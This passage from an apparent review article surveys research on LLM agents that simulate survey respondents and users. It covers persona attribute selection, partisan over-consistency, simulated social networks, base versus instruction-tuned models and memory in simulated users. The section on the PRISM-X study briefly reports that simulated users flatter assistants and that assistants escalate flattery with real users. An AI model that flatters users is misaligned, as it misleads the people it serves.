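Here $p_i$ is the share of respondents who choose option $X_i$, $\mu$ is the average answer and $d$ is the distance between the ends of the scale. On a five-point scale, dissention is 1 if half the respondents choose 1 and half choose 5, but 0.19 if half choose 4 and half choose 5. The entropy is the same in both cases.

Answers to the selected questions have either very high or very low entropy. Americans split evenly on whether good manners are an especially important quality for children to learn at home. In Germany, the entropy for objecting to unmarried couples as neighbours is 0.057, which on a yes-or-no question means fewer than 1% of people object.

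Fröhling and colleagues asked six open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to predict each respondent's answer to a target question. They gave the model a persona built from that person's answers to five other questions. As a baseline, they asked each model the target question without a persona, once per respondent. They used Jensen-Shannon distance to compare the overall distribution of predictions with that of the respondents' real answers.

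With personas, the models came closer to the real distribution on contested questions than on uncontested ones, while the reverse was true without personas. Averaged over all questions, personas beat the baseline whichever way the researchers chose the five attributes. In the German General Social Survey, however, the Llama models without personas did better on contested questions than on uncontested ones, and with some ways of choosing attributes, the Qwen models did better on uncontested ones. The pattern was also weaker in Germany than in the United States.

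### The default response

Fröhling and colleagues attribute this to the model's default response, the answer it gives without a persona, which tends towards the majority view. When nearly everyone holds that view, repeating the default is the best strategy, and a persona can only make the answers less accurate. A persona can help when people are divided, because the default is then wrong for many of them and the model needs information about each person to depart from it in the right cases.

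The following table works through an invented example with a question that has two answers.

| Question | Real split (%) | No persona | With personas | Distance, no persona | Distance, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested | 97/3 | 100/0 | 87/13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Contested | 50/50 | 100/0 | 65/35 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The personas move some agents away from the majority answer on both questions. This slightly increases the error on the uncontested question and removes most of the error on the contested one.

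Random answers would give an even lower distance on the contested question, so a lower distance shows that personas spread the answers out, but not that the right people gave the right answers. Better-chosen attributes gave better results, which is some evidence that the information itself matters. A comparison with randomly chosen attributes would be a stronger test, but Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run one.

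Personas may also restore too little disagreement. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had an older model, Llama 2 13B, label tweets about Brexit for hate speech under six individual personas modelled on the human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the personas ranged from 0.58 to 0.81, depending on the model's randomness settings, compared with 0.35 among the human annotators. In a second dataset, of abusive messages to chatbots, six of the eight personas resembled none of the human annotators.

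### Choosing the attributes

Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the five attributes. The simplest method worked best. It takes the five survey answers that correlate most strongly with the answer to the target question. Choosing attributes by the importance scores of a random forest, a standard statistical predictor, also worked well. Asking the language model to pick the five most useful questions worked less well, and asking it to score every question from 0 to 100 was worse still.

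The models' choices also varied across repeated runs of the same request. The attribute that the smallest models chose most often for a target question appeared in only about 15% of their lists, compared with 57% for Llama 3.3 70B. So a model may make good use of a relevant fact without being able to identify in advance which facts are relevant.

The comparison is not quite even, because the two best methods had access to respondents' real answers while the model was given only the wording of the questions. Needing real answers is also a practical problem, since a researcher who already has them for the target question has little reason to simulate them. Fröhling and colleagues suggest choosing the attributes using data on the same or a similar question, for instance from an existing survey.

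A few relevant attributes can work as well as many less relevant ones. Fröhling and colleagues cite an experiment by Hwang and colleagues (2023) in which giving the model a person's three past opinions closest in meaning to the new question worked as well as giving it the person's demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together. People with the same demographics still disagreed a good deal, so demographics alone were not enough to explain their answers.

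### Real and invented detail

Whether more detail helps seems to depend heavily on its source. Park and colleagues used real detail from interviews and surveys of the people they simulated. They left the survey questions being predicted out of the input so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. For the Big Five personality test, they left out every question about the trait being predicted.

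Their results look different depending on how accuracy is scaled. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the study, in which agents based on interviews reached about 85% of the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers, and agents with only demographics reached about 70%. In the current version, agents with only demographics barely beat always guessing the most common answer, so the 70% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

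Survey answers alone work about as well as the interview, according to Fröhling and colleagues' summary of the study. The benefit therefore probably comes from information about the particular person, not from the length or narrative form of an interview.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested richer personas that a model had mostly invented. The task was to predict whether a company's tweets and marketing emails would get a high or low response. Personas with only an age and a gender averaged 61.80% accuracy across industries. Detailed customer profiles were less accurate, at 52.66% when generated automatically and 50.74% when defined by experts.

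This is weaker evidence about individuals than Park and colleagues' study, because the agents' averaged predictions were compared with a whole audience's response, and no agent was checked against the person it described. The email test may also have been small. Accuracy was 70.00% with age and gender and 58.57% with the generated profiles. These percentages match 49 and 41 correct answers out of 70, so the difference may be eight emails.

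Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured how far apart the personas were inside the models, using each persona's internal activations averaged over its answers to a fixed set of questions. As they added education, decision style and background to age and gender, the average distance between personas in one 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 14.38 to 5.90. Rewording the personas made little difference, and longer descriptions of the same attributes did not steadily reduce the distance, so length alone can't explain the fall. The distance fell more steeply in models trained to follow instructions than in the base models they came from.

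Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether groups that disagree in real life disagree in simulation, because internal similarity alone does not mean the answers are inaccurate. The correlation between real and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 in the results they highlight. But they had selected only pairs of groups that disagree strongly, and having so little variation in real disagreement tends to weaken any correlation.

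Personas that combined education with gender, or gender with religion, matched human answers relatively well, while combining political identity or income with other attributes often made the match worse. By contrast, in work by Giorgi and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Fröhling and colleagues, political ideology had the most influence on persona-based answers and gender the least. The tasks differ, but an attribute may well change a model's answers a great deal without bringing them closer to people's.

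Irrelevant details in a persona can make a model less accurate. Fröhling and colleagues cite experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) in which adding names or favourite colours lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. Those tasks had correct answers, so the experiments measured skill rather than resemblance to a person, but irrelevant details can presumably distort survey answers too. The risk is greater when a model writes the persona, because it can add any number of plausible details that have no connection to a real person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that current ad hoc methods of generating personas lead to systematic biases in the simulations that use them.

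### One trait inside a full profile

If a designer knows how much a trait changes an agent's answers on its own, it would be convenient to assume that it does the same inside a full profile. Zhou and colleagues tested this on questions with two possible answers, A and B. They measured the model's preference by its log odds:

$$z=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The effect of a trait is the change in $z$ when the prompt gives the trait one value instead of another, such as high risk tolerance instead of low. Zhou and colleagues first measured this effect with a short prompt that stated only the trait. They then measured it again by changing the trait within a long generated profile and keeping the rest of the profile fixed.

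Inside the full profile, a trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. Suppose a trait on its own raises the probability of answer A from 50% to 73%, a change of 1 in log odds. Inside the full profile, it would raise the probability to between 50.5% and 52.5%.

These figures come from base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that haven't been trained to follow instructions, so they may not hold for the models that most simulations use. The remaining effects are also so small that rounding in the computation matters, and repeating the Qwen2.5 runs at higher precision changed some of the results. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the other traits' meaning from the effect of the profile's length or the trait's position in it.

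When researchers inserted a trait into the profile given to Qwen2.5, scaling down trait effects by separate factors for different traits and types of question predicted new answers much better than using one common factor. Measuring each trait separately and scaling them all down by the same amount therefore did not work well. When the researchers replaced an existing field instead, they found no significant advantage to separate factors.

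Even changing the wording can make old measurements less useful. In all six models that Zhou and colleagues tested with changed wording, estimates fitted to the new wording did better than those carried over from the old. Someone who wants to know what a trait does in a particular persona therefore has to test it in that persona, with the prompt they intend to use.

### Attitudes and behaviour

The best kind of persona also depends on what the agent has to do. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds on 30 tests from published studies of people. One kind gave only age, sex, education and income. Another added an invented biography, a third described the person's general approach to security and privacy, and a fourth described traits relevant to the specific test. The study covered twelve models, with scores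 from 0 to 100.

Averaged over all the tests, the four kinds of persona scored within a point of each other, between 58.66 and 59.50, but results differed widely between types of test. On attitude questionnaires, personas describing a general approach to privacy did best, at 71.87, and those written for the specific test did worst, at 54.46. On tests of behaviour, the personas written for the test did best, at 58.55, but only by 1.9 points over plain demographics.

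One questionnaire item, which asks whether people shred or burn personal documents before disposing of them, suggests why. When the personas described a general approach to privacy, 461 of 759 agents chose the highest answer and the rest chose lower ones, some because they had no shredder. With test-specific personas, 754 chose the highest answer. These descriptions in effect determined nearly every agent's answer, which removed the variation that a real population has.

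To simulate a behavioural experiment, agents must respond to one detail of the situation. In one such experiment, real people disclosed more when a website linked to its privacy policy. Agents given a general approach to privacy gave false information almost every time, with or without the link. Agents with test-specific personas all gave false information without the link, but only 21 of 100 did so with it.

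The small advantage on behaviour deserves caution. A simulated population that did not respond to the experimental change would score 50 on these tests, so 58.55 is not a strong result. The scoring formula, as published, can also reward agents that overreact, because it gives more points for a larger effect, up to a hundredfold difference, whatever the size of the effect in people.

Test-specific personas sometimes failed badly on behaviour too. In an experiment on whether people disclose more on a casual website than on a professional one, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.14 with demographics but 1.05 with a test-specific persona, which made the agents distrust the casual site. The effect of these personas also varied by model. On the attitude tests, switching from demographics to test-specific personas lowered GPT-5's score from 67.55 to 40.35 but raised GPT-4.1 Nano's from 78.56 to 81.88.

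### Refining a persona against real behaviour

A designer can revise the persona until the agent behaves more like the person it simulates, instead of guessing which details matter. *DPRF* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a three-step loop called the Dynamic Persona Refinement Framework, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An agent with a generic persona first writes, say, a film review. A second agent compares this review with the real person's and lists differences in beliefs, goals, emotions or knowledge. A third rewrites the persona to reduce those differences, and the loop repeats.

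Yao and colleagues tested five models on debates, film reviews, interviews and two sets of social media posts about mental health. In these tests, the second agent had no fixed list of mental states to compare. The next table shows the average embedding similarity between the agent's text and the real text, before and after refinement, for the strongest and the smallest model.

| Type of text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 3B |
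|---|---|---|
| Posts about depression | 0.18 → 0.69 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| Film reviews | 0.31 → 0.66 | 0.32 → 0.35 |
| Posts about suicide risk | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| Debates | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Interviews | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.39 |

Most of the improvement came in the first three to five rounds. In an ablation with Claude, hiding the current persona from the agent that compares the texts made the results worse on nearly every measure.

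The large gains are hard to interpret because the loop refines each persona against the same text it then uses to score the result. The second agent sees the real review and states what the persona should include to produce something closer to it. The persona can therefore pick up the content of that review, such as what the writer thought of the ending, without describing the writer any better. One sign of this is that Claude's wording also moved towards the original, with a measure of shared word sequences rising from 0.11 to 0.38 for posts about depression and from 0.09 to 0.33 for film reviews. A persona that captured only someone's general outlook would be unlikely to reproduce so much of their phrasing.

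A fairer test would refine the persona on some of a person's texts and score it on others. The interview dataset would allow this, since it has 2,820 excerpts from 564 public figures, an average of five each. Yao and colleagues suggest that interviews are hard to simulate because answers depend on the interviewer, the topic and the speaker's aims at the time, and a fixed persona includes none of these.

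## When agents treat the persona as an instruction

The line "You are a strong Democrat" puts one survey answer into a prompt. Models tuned to follow instructions tend to treat such a line as an order to act like a strong Democrat at every opportunity. If 85% of strong Democrats support a policy, about 15 of a hundred agents given this line should not support it. But because every agent has the same line, all 100 will support the policy if each gives the answer that fits the line best.

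Some prompts explicitly instruct the model to follow its persona. The template in *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tells the model that its "thoughts, judgments, and reasoning should all reflect this identity". The template in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers for different kinds of user, says only that the traits should shape the person's choices "naturally".

Plain descriptions can have the same effect. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models short profiles of real respondents to US surveys, with age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the agents' answers as in the real ones. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as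 strongly correlated in the agents' answers as in the real ones. Political scientists have long found that most people form opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged keep closely to one ideology, but the simulated respondents behaved like ideologues. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models. Within each party, the spread of its answers was only 41% as wide as that of real respondents. It answered the whole questionnaire in a single reply, which may have made its answers more uniform.

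### Political statements in a simulated social network

In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) tested what happens when such agents interact. They built a simplified Twitter with 500 agents and based their personas on answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Their example is a 32-year-old data analyst in California who is slightly liberal and likes wine tasting. Her persona also says she is a strong Democrat, voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association.

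At each step, an agent reads ten posts. Five come from accounts it follows, and an algorithm picks the other five, favouring posts from the opposing party. The agent then reposts one of the ten, shares a news headline or does nothing. If it reposts, it sees the author's public profile and decides whether to follow them. Michailidis and Santos ran every condition with ten random seeds, for 5,000 steps each time.

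They first removed the agents' lists of loves and hates, then also party identity, and then also past vote. The agents kept their ideology ("slightly liberal") and the issues they care about. In the first set of runs, the researchers removed these statements only from the public profiles that other agents see. In the second, they also removed them from the internal persona, which guides the agent's own decisions.

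The *E-I index* measures how segregated the resulting network is:

$$EI=\frac{EL-IL}{EL+IL}$$

Here $EL$ is the number of external links (between agents of different parties) and $IL$ is the number of internal links (between agents of the same party). The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party and 0 if both kinds of link are equally common. A network with 20 external and 80 internal links has an index of −0.6.

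With full personas, almost no links crossed party lines. Editing the public profiles produced only small changes that were not statistically significant. Editing the internal personas raised the index significantly once both the love/hate lists and party identity were removed, and removing the past vote as well raised it further. The profiles may have mattered so little partly because an agent sees one only after it has decided to repost that author, when its own persona has already filtered out most opponents.

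Michailidis and Santos contrast the missing links with real Twitter data from Halberstam and Knight's study of the 2012 US election, in which 33% of liberal users followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. The users in that study all followed politicians, so they were probably more partisan than most people. The rate among ordinary users may therefore be higher, which would make the agents even less realistic.

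The experiment used one small model, GPT-4o mini, and Michailidis and Santos call their results preliminary. They nevertheless state that cross-party links were lacking because models treated persona statements as instructions. In a fuller study, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) found the same pattern in three more models and with a second way of choosing posts. They are more cautious about the cause here and suggest that a survey records where people stand on each question but often not how much they care, while a persona keeps every answer active all the time. For example, the prompt mentions the National Rifle Association before every decision, even when the agent represents a voter who rarely thinks about it.

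### Matching one benchmark

In the fuller study, the agents also answered a questionnaire before the simulation began. It asked them to rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings was 15 points larger for agents with full personas than for the survey respondents they represented. The conversion from survey to persona probably contributes to the difference, because it turns ratings of 90 or more into "love" and ratings of 10 or less into "hate". Other questions asked which party's members have traits such as honesty or selfishness, and whom the agent would follow.

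| Removed from the persona | Thermometer gap | Judgements of character and stated follows | Cross-party links in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points too large | As partisan as possible | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also party identity | Too small | Less partisan | Republicans near the Twitter figures |
| Also past vote | Too small | Less partisan still | Democrats near the Twitter figures |

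No row is right on every measure. The second row does best on the thermometer, but every agent in it still attributes all the good traits to its own party and all the bad ones to the other. The agents in the third and fourth rows, which do best on the network, like their opponents more than the real respondents do.

The evidence from removing statements until the output looks right is weak for another reason. Agents with full personas almost never cross party lines, and agents that knew nothing about politics would presumably cross them often. Removing political statements one at a time is therefore likely to bring the rate of crossing close to the real figure at some point, even if the agents choose whom to follow for quite different reasons than people do. Michailidis and colleagues recommend using ablations to find out how much a conclusion depends on the persona, and warn against using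 them to look for the correct persona.

They also tested whether other interests dilute the effect of politics, by telling half the agents that they love soccer and half that they hate it. Political segregation didn't change. As the political statements were removed, the network divided more along soccer lines, which fits the idea that the remaining statements gain weight. But soccer never divided the agents nearly as much as politics did. The model probably also draws on what it learned in training about which differences keep people apart, since soccer and politics should have had more similar effects if it followed every statement equally.

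### Action words and the story around them

A persona can work as an instruction only if the model can connect it to something the agent can do. Wang, Lester and Srivastava studied this in *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), using three text games with the same structure but different stories. The agent investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft in a mansion. In each game it can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played a total of 1,890 sessions with ten personas based on learning styles.

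The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona in how often agents read, talked and ran tests. Agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story, whichever model was playing. These habits often did not help. In two of the three models, agents that talked more in the medical story were less likely to solve the case.

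Personas affected how agents behaved within a single game, but these effects rarely carried over to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas by their behaviour in one game identified them correctly 10.4% of the time in a different game, where guessing would give 10%.

To see which personas carried over best between games, Wang and colleagues measured 16 features of each agent's behaviour, such as the share of its actions spent talking. They calculated how far each persona departed from the average in each game, then correlated these departures across games. A persona scores 1 if it departs from the average in the same way in every game, and about 0 if its departures in one game don't predict those in another.

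Wang and colleagues explain high consistency scores by "behavioural anchors", descriptions tied to a concrete action. For example, "prefers conversation" corresponds directly to the talk action. The number of anchors explained 65% of the variation in consistency scores. However, they counted a feature as an anchor if the persona departed from the average on it, in the same direction, in all three games, whatever the persona's wording. A high correlation is therefore expected, because consistent behaviour is part of the definition, and it is not strong evidence that action words predict actions. A plain count of action words in the persona did not significantly predict how well its behaviour carried over. One persona with no action words ranked second of ten for consistency, and one with four ranked ninth.

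A rewriting experiment with GPT-4o gives better evidence. One persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and its more abstract version values "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". The abstract version had a consistency score of 0.01, compared with 0.22 for the original. The agent with the abstract persona still talked more than average in all three games, but by a much smaller margin than with the original. Rewriting a second persona, which examines each available resource once, lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.37.

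These results suggest that concrete wording makes a persona's effects more stable. However, the rewrite of the first persona also replaced plain English with academic jargon, so some of the drop may come from the obscure wording. The scores are also noisy or model-specific, since the second persona ranked ninth in the main experiment but scored 0.86 here.

Even direct orders did not fully override the story. When Wang and colleagues told agents that at least 60% of their actions should be of one type, that type became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share still differed between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points.

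Agents also follow their personas less reliably when they have to act on them. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), the typical model kept to its persona's food preferences in 81.2% of survey tasks but only 49.3% of chat tasks, where another party could talk it into something else. The drop was much smaller for health habits and values. An agent that exaggerates its persona in a questionnaire can therefore still abandon it in a conversation.

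### Simulated users who recite their profiles

In conversation, agents that treat the persona as an instruction often recite it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries chat with four AI assistants and rank them. They then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their own description of their values and a statement of how they want AI to behave.

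A judge model rated the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

| Quality | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the persona | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Flattering or agreeing with the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

The simulated users repeated demographic details and snippets of their stated preferences word for word. This difference from the real people is partly expected, because the simulator has the profile in its prompt, while the real people had written theirs two years earlier. But a real person's age and values usually affect a conversation without being mentioned.

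The simulated users were also much more alike than the real users, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. They favoured safe, general topics such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real users brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent events missing from GPT-4o's training data.

Such users can still be good enough for a rough comparison of products. On average, they ranked the four assistants in the same order as real people. But the simulated user's favourite was the real person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Real people's ratings and rankings of the same conversations gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated users also strongly favoured the assistant shown first, ranking it best in 44.9% of trials and the one shown last in 7.2%, while real users showed only a slight preference for the last.

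The simulated users' eagerness to agree also changed how the assistant responded. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant tended to become more flattering in its next reply, but with simulated users it became less flattering. A developer who tested an assistant only on simulated users could therefore miss the escalating flattery that occurs between the assistant and real users. Kirk and colleagues point out that they tested a common but fairly naive method with one model, and that newer simulators may do better.

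### The argument for base models

Developers train a *base model* to continue text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant that follows instructions. Most role-play agents use this tuned model. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that they should not, and that many reported failures of simulated people come from asking an assistant to play them.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, set out the reasoning with a formula for what a person will say next:

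$$p^*(u\mid c)=\int p^*(u\mid c,z)\,p^*(z\mid c)\,dz$$

Here $u$ is the next utterance, $c$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is everything about the speaker that the conversation leaves open, such as their mood, beliefs and goals. The formula averages over all possible speakers, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Training on text by many people pushes a base model towards this average. If the prompt says only that the speaker is a Democrat, many different Democrats remain possible, and repeated samples should sound like different people. Training as an assistant rewards one helpful voice and makes the model more likely to treat the wording of the prompt as an instruction.

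The argument depends on the training text being representative of the people being simulated, which is doubtful for anyone who writes little online. It does fit an example from a travel-planning task in which the user has ten private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the assistant opens by asking how the user is, the real user and the base model both say they are fine, thanks. The tuned model says it is in town for the day and would like COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the models tested, tuned simulators expressed 2.8 to 6.6 assigned preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. The gap is somewhat inflated because the model that counted the preferences found them more easily when a simulator reused the original wording.

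Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Base models predicted the responses better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average effects were small (Cohen's d was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for those tuned to reason), but in the Qwen family the effect grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. More predictable output can't fully explain the difference, because the tuned models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less often. If tuning had only made the models give their most likely answer too often, that match rate would have stayed the same.

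Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar facts hardly changed the predictions of either kind of model, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, so using a base model did not make personas more informative about individuals.

### Playing a person and predicting a group

Which model is better also depends on what it is asked to do. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three base models and their tuned versions on 59 survey questions about economics. In one task, the models answered as individual members of a group, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, the models estimated the group's percentages directly. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

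| Model | Playing individuals: base | Playing individuals: tuned | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Tuned models were much worse at playing individuals. They also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, as one would expect if they treat group membership as an instruction. Base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size.

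The base models outperformed the tuned ones, but they scored about the same as spreading the answers evenly over all the options, which would give 0.271. They did clearly better than an even spread on a second measure, which takes the order of the options into account. The base models continued an interview, while the tuned ones followed an instruction to simulate a participant, so the difference in prompts may account for some of the gap. However, Binz and colleagues found that the harm from tuning persisted across several prompt formats.

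Asking Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned model, for the percentages gave the best score, 0.142. Someone who needs only the overall split of opinion may therefore not need role-play.

### The costs of base models

Base models sometimes go off topic, and over a long conversation their replies can drift from what the user wanted. They can also produce harmful text that tuning would have suppressed, though this makes some studies, such as tests of content moderation, more realistic. If the prompt gives only a few traits, the model may generate a different person on every run. To address this, Kang has a base model write long first-person life stories, in response to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", and matches them to the demographics of the people being simulated.

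The most practical obstacle is that developers don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so nobody outside those companies can check whether the advantage of base models persists at that level. Base models also don't solve the problem of simulating ignorance, because their training data includes the textbook that a simulated pupil hasn't read.

Kang and colleagues combine the two kinds of model in a "tandem" method, in which a base model writes several possible replies and a tuned model picks one without changing it. In task-oriented conversations, this method produced sequences of requests, answers and other moves that were closer to those of real users than either kind of model produced alone. In Reddit conversations, its replies were nearly as varied as the base model's.

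### Better prompts for tuned models

There is still a good case for tuned models, which are easier to control and include the most capable models available. Given detailed information about a real person, they can simulate that person fairly well, as Park and colleagues' interview-based agents show. Further training need not make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments, predicted human behaviour better than its base model, even on new tasks (d = 0.28).

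If a tuned model treats the persona as an instruction, a designer can try to write more realistic instructions. *Back in Style* (2026) specifies how often a simulated user should ask questions, hedge or use filler words, instead of only describing what kind of person they are.

Bang and colleagues write exceptions to an agent's usual politics into its persona. Each persona includes a level of political engagement, a set of values and, for some issues, a statement that the agent's views are more liberal or more conservative than those of most people who share its politics. Highly engaged agents get no such exceptions, while agents with little interest in politics get them on about 80% of issues. The exceptions stay the same each time the agent answers, so it should give the same unusual opinions in a second survey.

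This stability is the main advantage over simpler fixes. Asking a Qwen model for more diversity, raising its randomness setting or adding a life story also weakened the excessive correlations, but mostly by making the answers more random. When these agents answered twice, they were only 33–59% as consistent as real people who retook the survey ten days later. Agents with built-in exceptions were 95% as consistent, with about the same error in the correlations. When Bang and colleagues forced the other agents to answer as consistently as people do, their errors became much larger.

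The method draws the exceptions at random, so it can make a simulated population more realistic without making any agent more like the person it represents. It also adjusts the final answers to match how each party answered the same questions in a real survey, so it is less useful for questions that nobody has asked yet. It produced only a partial improvement on GPT-6.1-Sol, the model with the most rigid partisans.

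## Stored facts and interaction history

A persona description can specify that a shopper is careful with money. Background memory can add that he needs a laptop before term starts, that his last one broke after a year, and that he has already rejected two models on price. The agent can reveal these facts, stay consistent with them, and use them to keep track of what it has tried. Removing them often makes an agent perform worse, but sometimes this is because it can no longer do the task rather than because it has become less like a person.

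### The generative agents study

Memory became a standard part of role-play agents after the 2023 study *Generative Agents*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which put 25 agents in a simulated small town. Each agent kept a dated, plain-English list of what it observed. Before acting, it retrieved the records that scored highest for recency, importance and relevance to the situation. When enough important events had accumulated, the model generated general conclusions from them and stored these as new memories, a step called reflection. Each agent also wrote a plan for the day and revised it when something unexpected happened.

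To find out which parts mattered, the researchers interviewed the agents after two simulated days, and 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were. The full system came first, followed by the version without reflection and then the version without reflection or planning. Answers that crowd workers wrote in the agents' place came fourth. The version with no observations, reflections or plans came last.

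This was a cumulative ablation, so it can't show what reflection would add to an agent without plans. Some questions were also about people the agents had met or what they would be doing at a given hour. An agent without memory can only guess the answers, so the ranking partly measures recall. The study showed that memory makes agents more believable, but it didn't compare the town with a real one, so it left open whether memory also makes them behave more like people.

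### Something to reveal

Lv and colleagues simulate people who use an AI assistant for work. Of the 16,000 real sessions they analysed, 76% had more than one user message, and the median among those was ten. People add requirements as they go, react to what the assistant produces and correct its mistakes, so a simulated user that has only a one-line request soon runs out of things to say.

*PersonaForge* therefore gives each simulated user a few "connected memories", which the assistant can't see. One simulated user is a finance manager working on an acquisition through an Irish company. The memories cover a proposed tax structure, a comparison of taxes in Ireland, Singapore and Hong Kong, and how to register with the Irish tax authority. The agent can bring these up one at a time. If the assistant asks a question, the agent can answer from memory instead of inventing something it later contradicts.

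For the ablation, Lv and colleagues ran 40 personas under six conditions, producing 240 conversations. They compared the full prompt with versions that lacked personality traits, human flaws, behaviour settings or connected memory, and with a minimal prompt. They measured the number of turns, the length of follow-up messages relative to the first, the variety of vocabulary, the average message length, how often the user changed topic, and how much message length varied. The table shows effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) for all but the last of these measures. A positive number means the full prompt scored higher, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

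| Removed | Turns | Follow-up ratio | Vocabulary | Message length | Topic changes | Significant, of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.24* | 0.12 | −0.21 | 1 |
| Flaws | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.44* | 1 |
| Behaviour settings | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.07 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Connected memory | −0.09 | 0.31* | −0.33* | 0.44* | −0.36* | 4 |
| All but the minimum | 0.40* | 0.44* | −0.53* | 0.43* | −0.34* | 5 |

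Memory was the only part whose removal on its own shifted more than one measure. Removing personality and removing flaws each shifted one measure, but with 30 comparisons, those two results could easily be false positives.

Lv and colleagues take the large effect of the minimal prompt as evidence that the three trait components overlap. Whether this follows depends on what the minimal prompt contains. They describe it in one place as lacking those three components, and in another as keeping only the fixed rules and "background". If the connected memories were missing too, their absence could explain much of the effect. The last two rows of the table are similar enough that this is a real possibility.

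Lv and colleagues put the most emphasis on their finding about disclosure. Follow-up messages averaged 80% of the length of the first message with the full prompt, 58% without memory, and 54% with the minimal prompt. Lv and colleagues interpret the shorter follow-ups as simulated users putting all their information into the first message when they have no memories to draw on.

But the ratio compares only the lengths of messages, and a short follow-up may contain the crucial fact while a long one repeats an earlier request. The ratio can also fall because the follow-ups get shorter, without any change in the first message. That fits the table, in which messages were shorter on average without memory. The agents may have had less to say later. Vocabulary isn't independent evidence, because longer texts repeat more words and so score lower for variety. All 240 conversations come from simulated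 users, so they can't show whether 80% is closer to real behaviour than 58%.

Lv and colleagues also trained an assistant, Qwen3.5-27B, on the simulated conversations and tested it on 138 tasks. Training on conversations from the full simulator raised its score from 76.2 to 80.3. The score reached 78.9 when the simulated users had no connected memory and 78.2 when they had no flaws or traits. Removing the flaws and traits therefore reduced the benefit of training at least as much as removing connected memory, although traits had seemed to matter less for behaviour. Both losses are small compared with the uncertainty in the overall gain (95% interval 1.9 to 6.4 points).

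The content of the memories may also matter. Another version of the simulator first picks a persona, then invents a request and memories for it. It gave one estate agent largely unrelated memories of a colleague's spreadsheet, some pharmaceutical shares and a client's down payment. The main version starts with a real user's request and infers a person who might have sent it, so the memories tend to concern one continuing problem. Training on conversations from the persona-first version raised the assistant's score by only 1.2 points, which was not significant.

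### Can people tell?

Lv and colleagues ran a blind human-or-AI test with 16 transcripts per condition, which averaged about six user messages each. Raters judged the user to be human in 75% of cases for real sessions, 72% for the full simulator, 66% for an ablated version and 62% for the persona-first version.

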